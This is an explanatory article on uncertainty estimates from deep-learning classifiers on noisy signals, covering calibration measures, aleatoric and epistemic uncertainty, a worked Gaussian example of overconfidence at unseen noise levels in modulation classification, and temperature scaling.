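# Uncertainty estimates from deep-learning classifiers on noisy signals: single networks, ensembles and Bayesian models compared

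## What does it mean for a classifier to be uncertain about a noisy signal?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a few seconds of heart recording as a normal or an abnormal rhythm, or a radio transmission by its type of encoding. For data like these, the program is now usually a deep neural network, which learns from labelled examples. Its accuracy falls as noise increases, until its answers are little better than guesses. Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that gives each answer a number to help the user judge how far to trust it.

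An uncertainty estimate lets a system withhold its least certain answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) calls the component that does this a supervisor. It accepts a prediction when the uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise starts a fallback, such as stopping a self-driving car at the roadside or passing an image to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reviewed 53 papers, nearly all on recordings of the brain, heart, eyes or muscles, and found that 34% used uncertainty to reject difficult cases. A neurologist takes about two hours to score one night of a patient's sleep from an electroencephalogram. If a classifier reliably marked the stretches it was uncertain about, the neurologist would have to check only those.

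Radio signals are a convenient test case because engineers can simulate a transmission and add a chosen amount of noise. A transmitter carries data by varying a wave's amplitude, frequency or phase according to an agreed scheme, called its modulation. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) switches the wave between two phases, and quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) uses four. Automatic modulation classification (AMC) is the task of identifying the scheme from a short stretch of received samples when the sender has not announced it. Plotted as points on a plane, clean BPSK samples form two tight clusters and clean QPSK samples form four. Noise scatters the points, and once the scatter is wider than the gaps between clusters, the two plots look much alike. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) uses this task to compare a single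 convolutional network, an ensemble of networks and a Bayesian network.

### From a noisy signal to a confidence score

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers usually state it in decibels:

$$\text{SNR in dB} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At 20 dB the signal has a hundred times the power of the noise, at 10 dB ten times, and at 3 dB about twice. At 0 dB the two are equal. Below 0 dB the noise is stronger. The signal has a tenth of the noise's power at −10 dB and a hundredth at −20 dB.

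From the received samples the network computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the receiver must classify a signal as BPSK, QPSK or 8PSK (a scheme with eight phases), and the network returns logits of 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The receiver therefore classifies the signal as BPSK, and its confidence, the probability of the chosen class, is 0.84.

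Adding 100 to every logit changes none of these numbers, since only the differences count. Halving every logit leaves BPSK in front but lowers the confidence to 0.63. Confidence therefore depends on the scale of the logits, which training determines, and the formula does not guarantee that a network with a confidence of 0.84 is right 84% of the time. A softmax score can stay high even when the answer is a guess. Softmax scores still provide an estimate of uncertainty, though "possibly not very well", as de Jong and colleagues put it in reply to a common belief in their field that ordinary networks cannot provide one at all. They want every method that needs more computation compared with this baseline.

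### Calibration and ranking

A receiver is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls a model overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident when it is lower. He considers overconfidence worse because it creates a false sense of security. The same model can be overconfident at one confidence level and underconfident at another. Checking calibration requires many predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

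Ranking requires only that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. Weiss and Tonella base their definition of uncertainty quantification entirely on this requirement. For a classifier, the uncertainty score must rise strictly with the chance of an error, but its units do not matter. This is enough for a supervisor, because its designer can set the threshold anywhere. Someone who has to weigh the answer against other evidence, or calculate the expected cost of acting on it, needs the value of the score to be accurate.

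A classifier can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two receivers each classify 100 transmissions, all either BPSK or QPSK, and get 70 right. Receiver A assigns a confidence of 0.70 to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to find the 30 mistakes. Receiver B assigns 0.99 to its right answers and 0.95 to its wrong ones. A threshold of 0.97 would remove every mistake and keep every correct answer, but Receiver B is poorly calibrated because the answers it gives with 95% confidence are all wrong.

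B's fault is much easier to repair than A's. Once tests have shown that B is usually wrong when it gives a score of 0.95, an engineer can replace that score with a number near zero. This doesn't help A, because its scores are all alike. De Jong and colleagues make the general point that post-hoc calibration, which rescales a finished model's probabilities, cannot separate correct from incorrect predictions any better than the original scores did.

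### Three measures and what they miss

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary of calibration. The evaluator sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin $B$ with the share of right answers there, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{B} \frac{|B|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{accuracy}(B) - \text{confidence}(B) \bigr|$$

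Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses only the probability that the model gave to the true class $y_n$ of each input $x_n$:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where the truth $t_{nc}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} (p_{nc} - t_{nc})^2$$

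Some authors leave out the division by $C$, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable. Lower values are better on all three measures. For the prediction of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the NLL is 0.17 and the Brier score is 0.01 if the signal was BPSK. If it was 8PSK, they rise to 3.17 and 0.55.

NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a useless model can get a perfect score on it. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the standard example of a model that ignores its input and always returns the class frequencies. With three equally common modulations, this model gives each a probability of one third and is right a third of the time. Its ECE is therefore zero, but its NLL is 1.10 and its Brier score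 is 0.22, whereas a perfect model would score zero on both.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal bins, all of receiver B's answers fall between 0.9 and 1.0, and the ECE is 0.278. It rises to 0.292 if the bins are narrow enough to separate 0.95 from 0.99. Valdenegro-Toro notes that too few bins hide detail and too many leave some empty, and he finds no best number. The ECE also does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

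Calibration errors at different noise levels can cancel out. A classifier might always report a confidence of 0.70, but be right 90% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB and 50% of the time at −10 dB. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 70% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though its confidence is off by 20 percentage points at both noise levels. An ECE pooled over many noise levels is therefore weak evidence about calibration at any one of them.

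The proper scores also have weaknesses, and Ovadia and colleagues list one for each. NLL can put too much weight on very small probabilities. If the model gave the true class a probability of 0.001, the NLL is 6.9, ten times that of an even guess between two classes, and a few such cases can dominate the average. The Brier score has an upper limit, but it is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. When a rare class does occur, the score is almost the same whether the model gave it 0.001 or 0.00001.

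Neither score measures ranking directly, as the two imaginary receivers show.

| | Receiver A | Receiver B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its 70 right answers | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Confidence in its 30 wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.28 |
| NLL | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Mistakes that a threshold can remove without losing a right answer | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

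All three measures favour A, but a receiver that may abstain would do far better with B. Evaluating ranking requires separate measures, such as the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Noise in the signal and gaps in the training

A classifier may be uncertain because the input does not determine the class. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and further training cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more or better training data would reduce it. Weiss and Tonella illustrate the difference with handwritten digits. A stroke that could be a 1 or a 4 causes aleatoric uncertainty, because nobody can tell which the writer meant. A Roman "IV" is clearly a four, but it causes epistemic uncertainty in a network trained only on Arabic numerals, which cannot recognise it.

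Noise can cause both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In biosignals, de Jong and colleagues count a disconnected lead or a clipped recording as aleatoric, because the information is lost. They count baseline drift and power-line interference as epistemic, because these obscure the signal without destroying it, and a better model could learn to classify it correctly. The same holds in radio. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 dB, a short stretch of BPSK may be indistinguishable from QPSK for any receiver, and only a longer recording would help. At 0 dB, a receiver trained only on signals at 10 dB or above may fail on signals that a better-trained one would classify correctly.

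*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as either, depending on the type of model and the features it receives. For instance, heavy filtering before classification discards information, which turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty for the model.

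To estimate the two amounts, researchers usually work with entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and for two classes it peaks at $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, when each has half. Now let $M$ networks, the members, each make a prediction $p_m$ for the same input, and let $\bar p$ be the average of their predictions. Then

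$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{mean entropy of the members}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Researchers usually interpret predictive entropy as the total uncertainty, the members' mean entropy as the aleatoric part, and the mutual information $I$ as the epistemic part. Mutual information measures disagreement between members. It is the amount one learns about the predicted class by finding out which member made the prediction, so it is zero when all the members agree.

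Suppose two networks classify signals as either BPSK or QPSK. On one signal, the first network returns (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each prediction alone has an entropy of only 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. On another signal, both networks return (0.5, 0.5). The average is the same as before, but each prediction now has the same entropy as the average, so the mutual information is zero. A user who saw only the averages could not tell the two cases apart. The networks have learned conflicting rules in the first case, which more training data might reconcile, while in the second they agree that the signal could be either. The mutual information is always zero for a single network, because it has no other member to disagree with.

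Variance gives a similar split, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers. For the conflicting pair, the total variance of the BPSK label is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, of which 0.09 is the average of the members' own variances and 0.16 is the variance between their predictions. For the pair that agrees, the total is also 0.25, but all of it comes from the members' own variances.

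The entropy identity is mathematically correct, but whether its two terms isolate the two kinds of uncertainty is disputed. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2023 critique by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information stays low when the members' predictions differ but are all spread out across the classes. For example, two networks that return (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favor opposite classes, yet their mutual information is only 0.02 nats. This matters for noisy signals because predictions on them are normally spread out. *An Isotropic Approach* also cites 2025 work by Tomov and colleagues in which estimators of epistemic uncertainty fell to near-random performance once the data contained a non-trivial amount of aleatoric uncertainty.

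Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic terms also causes problems when the ensemble members are confident. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that with a finite number of members, some combinations of the two terms cannot occur. For $M$ members, the terms constrain each other when the members' mean entropy is below $\ln 2 / M$, which is 0.14 nats for five members. When all the members are very confident, the aleatoric term must exceed the epistemic one, whatever the real source of the uncertainty. (For more than two classes, the exact boundary rests on a conjecture, which their simulations support.) In their tests on images, the aleatoric term was often better than the epistemic term at detecting classes absent from training, although the epistemic term is the one meant to detect them.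 De Jong and colleagues still recommend the split as the best-established option, but they regard the terms as "best estimates" and advise against systems that would, for example, order a new recording for one kind of uncertainty and call in a clinician for the other. The same caution seems right for radio signals.

### Seen and unseen noise

A noise level is seen if the training data covered it and unseen otherwise. For a receiver trained at signal-to-noise ratios between 0 and 20 dB, 5 dB is seen and −10 dB is unseen. A signal at 30 dB is also unseen, even though it is cleaner than anything in the training data.

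For a noise level that was in the training data, engineers can set aside some labelled recordings, count the errors at each degree of confidence and correct the scores. If the training data were plentiful, most of the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. For a noise level that wasn't in the training data, they have no labelled recordings in which to count errors, and there is epistemic uncertainty as well. Valdenegro-Toro adds that a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is invalid outside the training set, because the model learned that estimate from the training data.

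A small calculation by Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, shows why good behaviour at seen levels does not carry over. Suppose that $N$ past signals resembled the present one and that $s$ of them were BPSK. A simple estimate of the probability of BPSK is

$$\frac{s + \alpha}{N + 2\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the estimate leans towards even odds. With $\alpha = 0$ it equals the observed frequency, which is what calibration asks for. But after a single BPSK signal that estimate is already 1, complete certainty from one observation. With $\alpha = 1$ it is two thirds, and with no observations at all it is one half. After 900 BPSK signals out of 1,000 the choice hardly matters, since both versions give 0.90. Where data are plentiful, then, calibration is a sensible target and the lean does no harm. Where there are none, the lean towards even odds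 is exactly what a user would want, and a calibration test on familiar data gives no indication of whether a model has it.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that image classifiers calibrated on familiar pictures did not stay calibrated as distortions grew stronger. In 2025, Grefsrud and colleagues tested six algorithms on artificial two-class data. All six were reasonably well calibrated on test data like the training data, but none of the four deep-learning methods became consistently more uncertain far away from it. They used only three datasets and warn against generalising, though their result agrees with the earlier one. Some systems instead return a prediction set, which is a list of candidate classes built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The usual guarantee of that rate also depends on new signals resembling the ones used to set up the system.

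The three types of model provide different measures of uncertainty when the noise is unfamiliar. A single convolutional neural network (CNN) slides learned filters along the samples and returns one set of softmax probabilities, which must provide both the predicted class and the estimate of its uncertainty. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks of one design, trained separately from different random starts, and the disagreement among them provides an additional uncertainty score. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. It averages the predictions made with weights drawn from that distribution, and the spread of those predictions can be used in the same way as disagreement in an ensemble.

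## What should confidence do as the signal-to-noise ratio falls?

The standard for judging an uncertainty estimate is the exact probability of each class given the received signal, called the posterior. It follows from Bayes' rule. If class $c$ occurs with frequency $\pi_c$ and produces the signal $x$ with likelihood $p(x \mid c)$, then

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\pi_c \, p(x \mid c)}{\sum_k \pi_k \, p(x \mid k)}$$

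The ideal classifier always chooses the class with the highest posterior probability, which gives it the highest possible accuracy. Its confidence is that probability, so it is perfectly calibrated. When its confidence is 0.8, for example, it is right 80% of the time. Its average confidence therefore equals its accuracy, and this holds at each noise level if it uses the correct likelihoods for that level.

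Adding independent noise to a signal cannot raise the best achievable accuracy. If a classifier is right 90% of the time at 0 dB, anyone with a 10 dB signal can match that accuracy by adding random noise until the signal reaches 0 dB and then running the same classifier. The best accuracy at 10 dB is therefore at least 90%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCal*, call the noisier signal a "Blackwell-garbled experiment", after the statistician David Blackwell, and build this principle into the training of a calibration method for radio classifiers.

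The argument applies only to the best classifier at each noise level. A cruder detector can benefit from noise, an effect known as stochastic resonance. For example, a detector that responds only to values above 1 never registers a steady signal of 0.9, but a little noise pushes some of the values over the threshold. According to *Interplay between Detection Strategies and Stochastic Resonance Properties* (2015), added noise can improve only suboptimal detectors.

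As noise grows, any given signal becomes almost equally probable under every class. The likelihoods in Bayes' rule then cancel, and the posterior approaches the class frequencies. If all modulations are equally common, each probability approaches about 9% (1/11) with 11 modulations and about 4% with 24. If 70% of transmissions were BPSK, however, the ideal confidence would level off at 70%, since a receiver that always answered BPSK would be right that often.

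Trained networks also approach chance in very strong noise. *AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2025) compared several networks on 11 modulations, and all of them scored below 30% accuracy between −20 and −12 dB. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Task Learning for Joint Modulation Recognition and SINR Estimation*, Nourolahi and Ghasemi (2026) simulated four modulations in windows of 128 samples, and every classifier they tried was close to random guessing below 0 dB. These results don't establish the best achievable accuracy, because a classifier using the exact posterior might still do better. Finding that limit requires a problem simple enough to solve exactly.

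### Two classes in Gaussian noise

Suppose a sender transmits +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the channel adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The receiver gets one number, $x$, and must decide which value was sent. The signal power is 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $1/s^2$, and the noise variance is 0.1 at 10 dB, 1 at 0 dB and 10 at −10 dB.

With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, which can be treated as a single logit $z$. The probability of +1 is then $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The exact value of $z$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods:

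$$z = \ln \frac{p(x \mid +1)}{p(x \mid -1)} = \frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2x}{s^2}$$

Communications engineers call this the log-likelihood ratio. *Concatenated Forward Error Correction with KP4 and Single Parity Check Codes* (Lentner, Ben Yacoub and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula to analyse error correction in fibre-optic links. The same value of $x$ is much stronger evidence in a quiet channel than in a noisy one. If the receiver gets $x = 0.5$, the logit is 10 at 10 dB, 1 at 0 dB and 0.1 at −10 dB, so the probability of +1 falls from 99.995% to 73%, then 52%.

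The best decision is simply the sign of $x$. When the sender transmits +1, this is wrong only if the noise is below −1, so the best accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(1/s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. The result is 99.9% at 10 dB, 84.1% at 0 dB and 62.4% at −10 dB. A classifier that uses the correct $s$ has an average confidence equal to these figures.

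The receiver's confidence still varies from one signal to the next. At −10 dB, the correct confidence exceeds 88% only when the signal is larger than 10 in absolute value, which happens about once in 400 signals. Even correct confidence is therefore of limited use for finding errors at this noise level. If the receiver classifies only the more confident half of its signals, accuracy rises from 84% to 96% at 0 dB but only from 62% to 69% at −10 dB, and no uncertainty score calculated from $x$ could raise it more.

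If the sender repeats the same value $N$ times with independent noise, the logits add up and the best possible accuracy rises to $\Phi(\sqrt{N}/s)$. Ten repetitions at −10 dB give the same accuracy as one transmission at 0 dB, and a hundred give the same as one at 10 dB.

### A classifier frozen at 10 dB

Now suppose an engineer sets up the classifier at 10 dB, where the correct logit is $2x/0.1 = 20x$, and never changes it. At lower signal-to-noise ratios, its decisions are still the best possible because they depend only on the sign of $x$, but its confidence is wrong.

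| SNR | Accuracy, and ideal average confidence | Average confidence, frozen at 10 dB | The same, with inputs scaled to unit power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 dB | 96.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| 0 dB | 84.1% | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| −5 dB | 71.3% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| −10 dB | 62.4% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| −20 dB | 54.0% | 99.7% | 97.4% |

The frozen classifier's confidence falls slightly as the signal-to-noise ratio drops to 0 dB, then rises again while accuracy continues to fall. At −10 dB, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 37 percentage points. Its negative log-likelihood (NLL) there is about 16.5, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that always outputs 50%.

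Confidence rises because noise makes the received values larger in magnitude. The average absolute value of $x$ is 1.00 at 10 dB, 1.17 at 0 dB and 2.65 at −10 dB. A large positive value is strong evidence for +1 in a quiet channel but is mostly noise in a noisy one, and the frozen rule multiplies it by 20 in both cases.

The frozen classifier is unsure only when $x$ is close to zero. Its confidence is below 90% only if $x$ lies between −0.11 and 0.11. At 10 dB just 0.2% of signals fall in this band, because nearly all are close to +1 or −1. At 0 dB the noise has moved more of them towards the middle, and the share is 5.3%. At −10 dB the signals are spread so widely that many land far outside the band, and the share drops to 2.6%. The average shortfall from full confidence follows the same pattern. If $f$ is the probability density of $x$,

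$$1 - \text{average confidence} = \int \frac{f(x)}{1 + e^{20|x|}} \, dx \approx \frac{2 \ln 2}{20} \, f(0)$$

The approximation works when $f$ changes little across the narrow band. The density at zero is 0.242 at 0 dB and 0.120 at −10 dB, which gives shortfalls of 1.7% and 0.8%.

Many radio classifiers don't receive raw values like these. Nourolahi and Ghasemi, for example, divide each window of samples by the square root of its average power, so that every window has a power of about 1. This stops $|x|$ from growing but doesn't remove the overconfidence. In the two-class example, the total power of signal and noise is 1.1 at 10 dB and 11 at −10 dB. Over a long window, scaling therefore shrinks the values at −10 dB by a further factor of $\sqrt{10}$, and the frozen logit becomes about $6.3x$ instead of $20x$, while the correct logit is $0.2x$. Average confidence is still 97.4% and stays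 there however weak the signal becomes, because scaling gives even pure noise the same power as a good signal.

Without scaling, dividing the frozen logit by 100 would correct it at −10 dB, because $20x/100 = 0.2x$. At 0 dB the right divisor is 10. The divisor is the ratio of the new noise power to the old, so no single value is right at every noise level. Conventional receivers have the same problem when they pass log-likelihood ratios to an error-correcting decoder. *Non-Data-Aided Parameter Estimation in an Additive White Gaussian Noise Channel* derives estimators of the signal-to-noise ratio that use only the received samples, partly because such decoders need the factor that multiplies $x$. *Linear Correction of Mismatched L-values in BICM receivers* (2011) studies rescaling to correct ratios that are wrong for any reason, and notes that a full correction may have to be nonlinear.

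Rescaling is unnecessary if the task is only to rank signals received at one noise level. Both the frozen and the exact confidence increase with $|x|, so they rank the signals in the same order. Razeghi (2026), in *Soft GRAND under Channel Uncertainty*, proves a similar result for a decoder that tries possible corrections in order of probability. The order stays the same when only the scale of the noise changes, but it can change with the shape of the noise distribution.

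Ranking answers by their frozen logits fails when signals from different noise levels are mixed. A signal of 1 received at 10 dB has a frozen logit of 20, and a signal of 2 received at −10 dB has a frozen logit of 40, so the second answer looks more reliable. The correct logits are 20 and 0.4, which gives the second answer only a 60% chance of being right. A supervisor that withheld the answer with the lower frozen logit would keep the less reliable one.

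### Classifiers that calculate the likelihood

Engineers built modulation classifiers around the exact posterior long before they used deep networks for the task. *Asymptotic Properties of Likelihood Based Linear Modulation Classification Systems* (2012) describes these likelihood-based classifiers as optimal in the sense that they minimise the probability of a wrong classification. The survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G*, gives the formula for a known channel that adds only Gaussian noise. If a modulation uses $M$ points $a_1, \dots, a_M$ equally often, and the noise has variance $s^2$ in each of the plane's two dimensions, the likelihood of the samples $r_1, \dots, r_N$ is

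$$p(r_1, \dots, r_N \mid \text{modulation}) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{2\pi s^2} \exp\left(-\frac{|r_n - a_m|^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The likelihood sums over the constellation points because the receiver doesn't know which one the sender used for each sample. The receiver calculates the likelihood of every candidate modulation and chooses the modulation with the highest. If all the modulations are equally common, dividing each likelihood by the sum of all the likelihoods gives that modulation's posterior probability.

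For example, let BPSK use the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let QPSK use those two plus (0, 1) and (0, −1). At 10 dB, a sample at (1, 0) makes BPSK twice as likely as QPSK, because BPSK uses that point half the time and QPSK only a quarter of the time. Ten samples at the BPSK points make the odds 1,024 to 1 in favour of BPSK. A single sample at (0, 1) makes QPSK about 120 million times more likely than BPSK. At −10 dB, a sample at (1, 0) still favours BPSK and one at (0, 1) still favours QPSK, but each changes the odds by only about 1%.

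Small amounts of evidence can still add up over a long recording. Zhang and colleagues' survey cites a proof by Wei and Mendel that the likelihood method can separate any finite set of such constellations, given enough symbols. The drift of confidence towards the class frequencies therefore applies to recordings of a fixed length. A longer recording may compensate for a low signal-to-noise ratio, provided that the channel stays the same and its parameters are known.

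The parameters a likelihood-based classifier needs in advance are often unknown in practice. *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) lists carrier frequency, phase and symbol rate among these parameters, and adds that evaluating every candidate takes a lot of computation. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification* notes that the signal-to-noise ratio is also typically unknown at the receiver.

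One solution is the average likelihood ratio test, which averages the likelihood over every possible value of the unknown quantities, weighting each value by its probability. According to *Feature Extraction, Modulation and Recognition of Mixed Signal Based on SVM* (2022), it achieves the highest possible accuracy if the assumed distribution of the unknowns is correct. Suppose the two-class receiver knows only that the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 dB or −10 dB, with equal probability. For $x = 1$, averaging gives a confidence of 93%. For $x = 3$, it gives 65%, because a value so far from both +1 and −1 almost certainly came from the noisier channel. The frozen classifier is more than 99.99% confident in both cases.

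The averaged posterior is calibrated over the mixture of noise levels, but not at each level. At $x = 1$ it gives 93% confidence, yet nearly all of these answers are right at 10 dB and only 55% are right at −10 dB. The receiver cannot reliably tell these noise levels apart from a single value. With a long window of samples, it could estimate the noise from their scatter and come much closer to the correct confidence at each level.

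Averaging over several unknowns takes a lot of computation, so engineers also use approximations. The generalised likelihood ratio test replaces the average with a maximum, using the values of the unknowns that make each modulation fit best. Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey that this favours modulations with more points. When a 4-point signal is very noisy, for instance, a 16-point constellation usually has a point close to each sample, so it appears to fit better. The hybrid test avoids this bias by averaging over the transmitted symbols and maximising only over quantities such as the carrier phase. Using these maximised likelihoods in Bayes' rule may not give calibrated probabilities, even when the classifier is accurate.

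### From the example to a trained network

A neural network learns from labelled signals, so it does not need an explicit formula for the channel. If the training signals cover a range of noise levels, minimising the NLL pushes the network's probabilities towards the averaged posterior for that mixture, because the NLL is a proper scoring rule. With enough data and a suitable design, the network can learn to recognise strong noise and lower its confidence. If all the training signals are at 10 dB, minimising the loss does not train it to do this. A rule like $20x$ can fit those signals perfectly and still be unreliable at −10 dB.

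The two-class example is simpler than a real network. The frozen rule always makes the best decision, so only its confidence becomes less accurate, whereas a network may also lose accuracy that a better-trained one would keep. The rule's logit is a linear function of one variable, while a network combines many samples through nonlinear layers, and its confidence on unseen noise may rise or fall depending on what those layers have learned. Real channels can also add fading, interference and frequency errors, which rescaling a Gaussian cannot represent.

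A neural receiver shows the same kind of error on a smaller scale. The receiver, described in *Learning During Detection* (2026), estimates individual transmitted bits rather than the modulation. The paper measures calibration by finding the divisor that makes the receiver's log-likelihood ratios fit the data best, where 1 is ideal and higher values indicate overconfidence. The divisor was 0.97 on the channel the receiver was trained for and 1.48 on a changed channel without adaptation. The divisor of 100 in the two-class example is far larger because the noise power there increases a hundredfold and the classifier cannot detect the change.

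## Why can a softmax score stay high when the answer is a guess?

Engineers usually train a classifier by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also known as the cross-entropy loss, and this rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose that 70% of the training signals resembling a certain noisy input are BPSK and the rest are QPSK. If the network gives BPSK a probability of $q$, its average loss on these signals is

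$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1 - q)$$

The loss is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, falls to its minimum of 0.61 at $q = 0.7$, and rises to 1.39 at $q = 0.99$. The same holds for any number of classes, because the NLL is a proper scoring rule. With enough data, even a single network can therefore express aleatoric uncertainty at noise levels covered by its training data. De Jong and colleagues write that softmax probabilities are often quite good estimates, but that softmax neglects epistemic uncertainty, which makes a network overconfident where it lacks training data.

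A network can lower its confidence when noise is strong only if it can detect that noise. *Classification of Radio Signals Using Truncated Gaussian Discriminant Analysis* (2020) showed that a modulation classifier's features, the values its inner layers compute from the signal, can also be used to estimate the signal-to-noise ratio. At least 98% of the estimates were within 5 dB of the true value, and they were most accurate at low ratios, where modulations are hardest to tell apart.

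Some radio classifiers do become less confident as noise increases. In *Robust Automatic Modulation Classification with Fuzzy Regularization*, Liang, Sang and colleagues (2025) describe networks that give similar modulations nearly identical probabilities at low signal-to-noise ratios. They treat this as a fault, and their training method pushes similar classes further apart, which improved accuracy on benchmark datasets. But if noise has made two modulations indistinguishable, nearly equal probabilities are correct. Pushing the classes apart could then make the network overconfident, so calibration needs checking as well as accuracy.

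Training on very noisy inputs can also lead a network to a sensible rule. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026), networks learned to classify small images of digits, clothing and Japanese characters under heavy Gaussian noise. Their average logits closely matched a rule that compares the input with each class's average image. For a faint signal in Gaussian noise, the exact log-likelihood ratio depends on nearly the same comparison. This match in the logits does not establish that the resulting probabilities are calibrated.

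### Overfitting and temperature scaling

A network can overfit its training signals. Once it classifies them all correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by making its logits larger. Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 3 in favour of the right class on every training signal. Its confidence is 95% and its loss is 0.049. Doubling the logits raises the confidence to 99.8% and cuts the loss to 0.0025. Suppose also that the network is right on only 90% of new signals, with logits of the same size. Doubling the logits leaves the accuracy at 90% but raises the loss on new signals from 0.35 to 0.60.

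*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this in image classifiers. During one training run on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the test data got worse, so the network was choosing classes more accurately but estimating probabilities less well. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.85% for LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, and 16.53% for a 110-layer residual network (ResNet), whose average confidence was well above its accuracy. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECEs, as did networks with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues don't claim that any of these factors alone caused the miscalibration.

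Temperature scaling corrects the size of the logits after training. It divides all of them by the same positive number $T$, called the temperature:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c / T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k / T}}$$

An engineer chooses the temperature $T$ that minimises the NLL on labelled data held out from training. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

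On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same number, reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Giving each class its own divisor did no better, at 1.32%, and the fitted divisors were nearly equal. A more flexible correction that also mixed the logits of different classes overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE to 25.49%. The success of a single divisor fits the explanation that overfitting had mainly made the logits too large.

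Later studies found that large, accurate networks are not always overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) tested newer image classifiers and found no general trend towards worse calibration. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't rely on convolution, were among the best calibrated. Model size and the amount of pretraining didn't fully explain the differences, which suggests that architecture matters. Convolution alone doesn't cause poor calibration, though, because the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also lists BiT, a family of convolutional models based on ResNet, among the most accurate and best calibrated. The textbook concludes that the literature has not reached agreement on the question.

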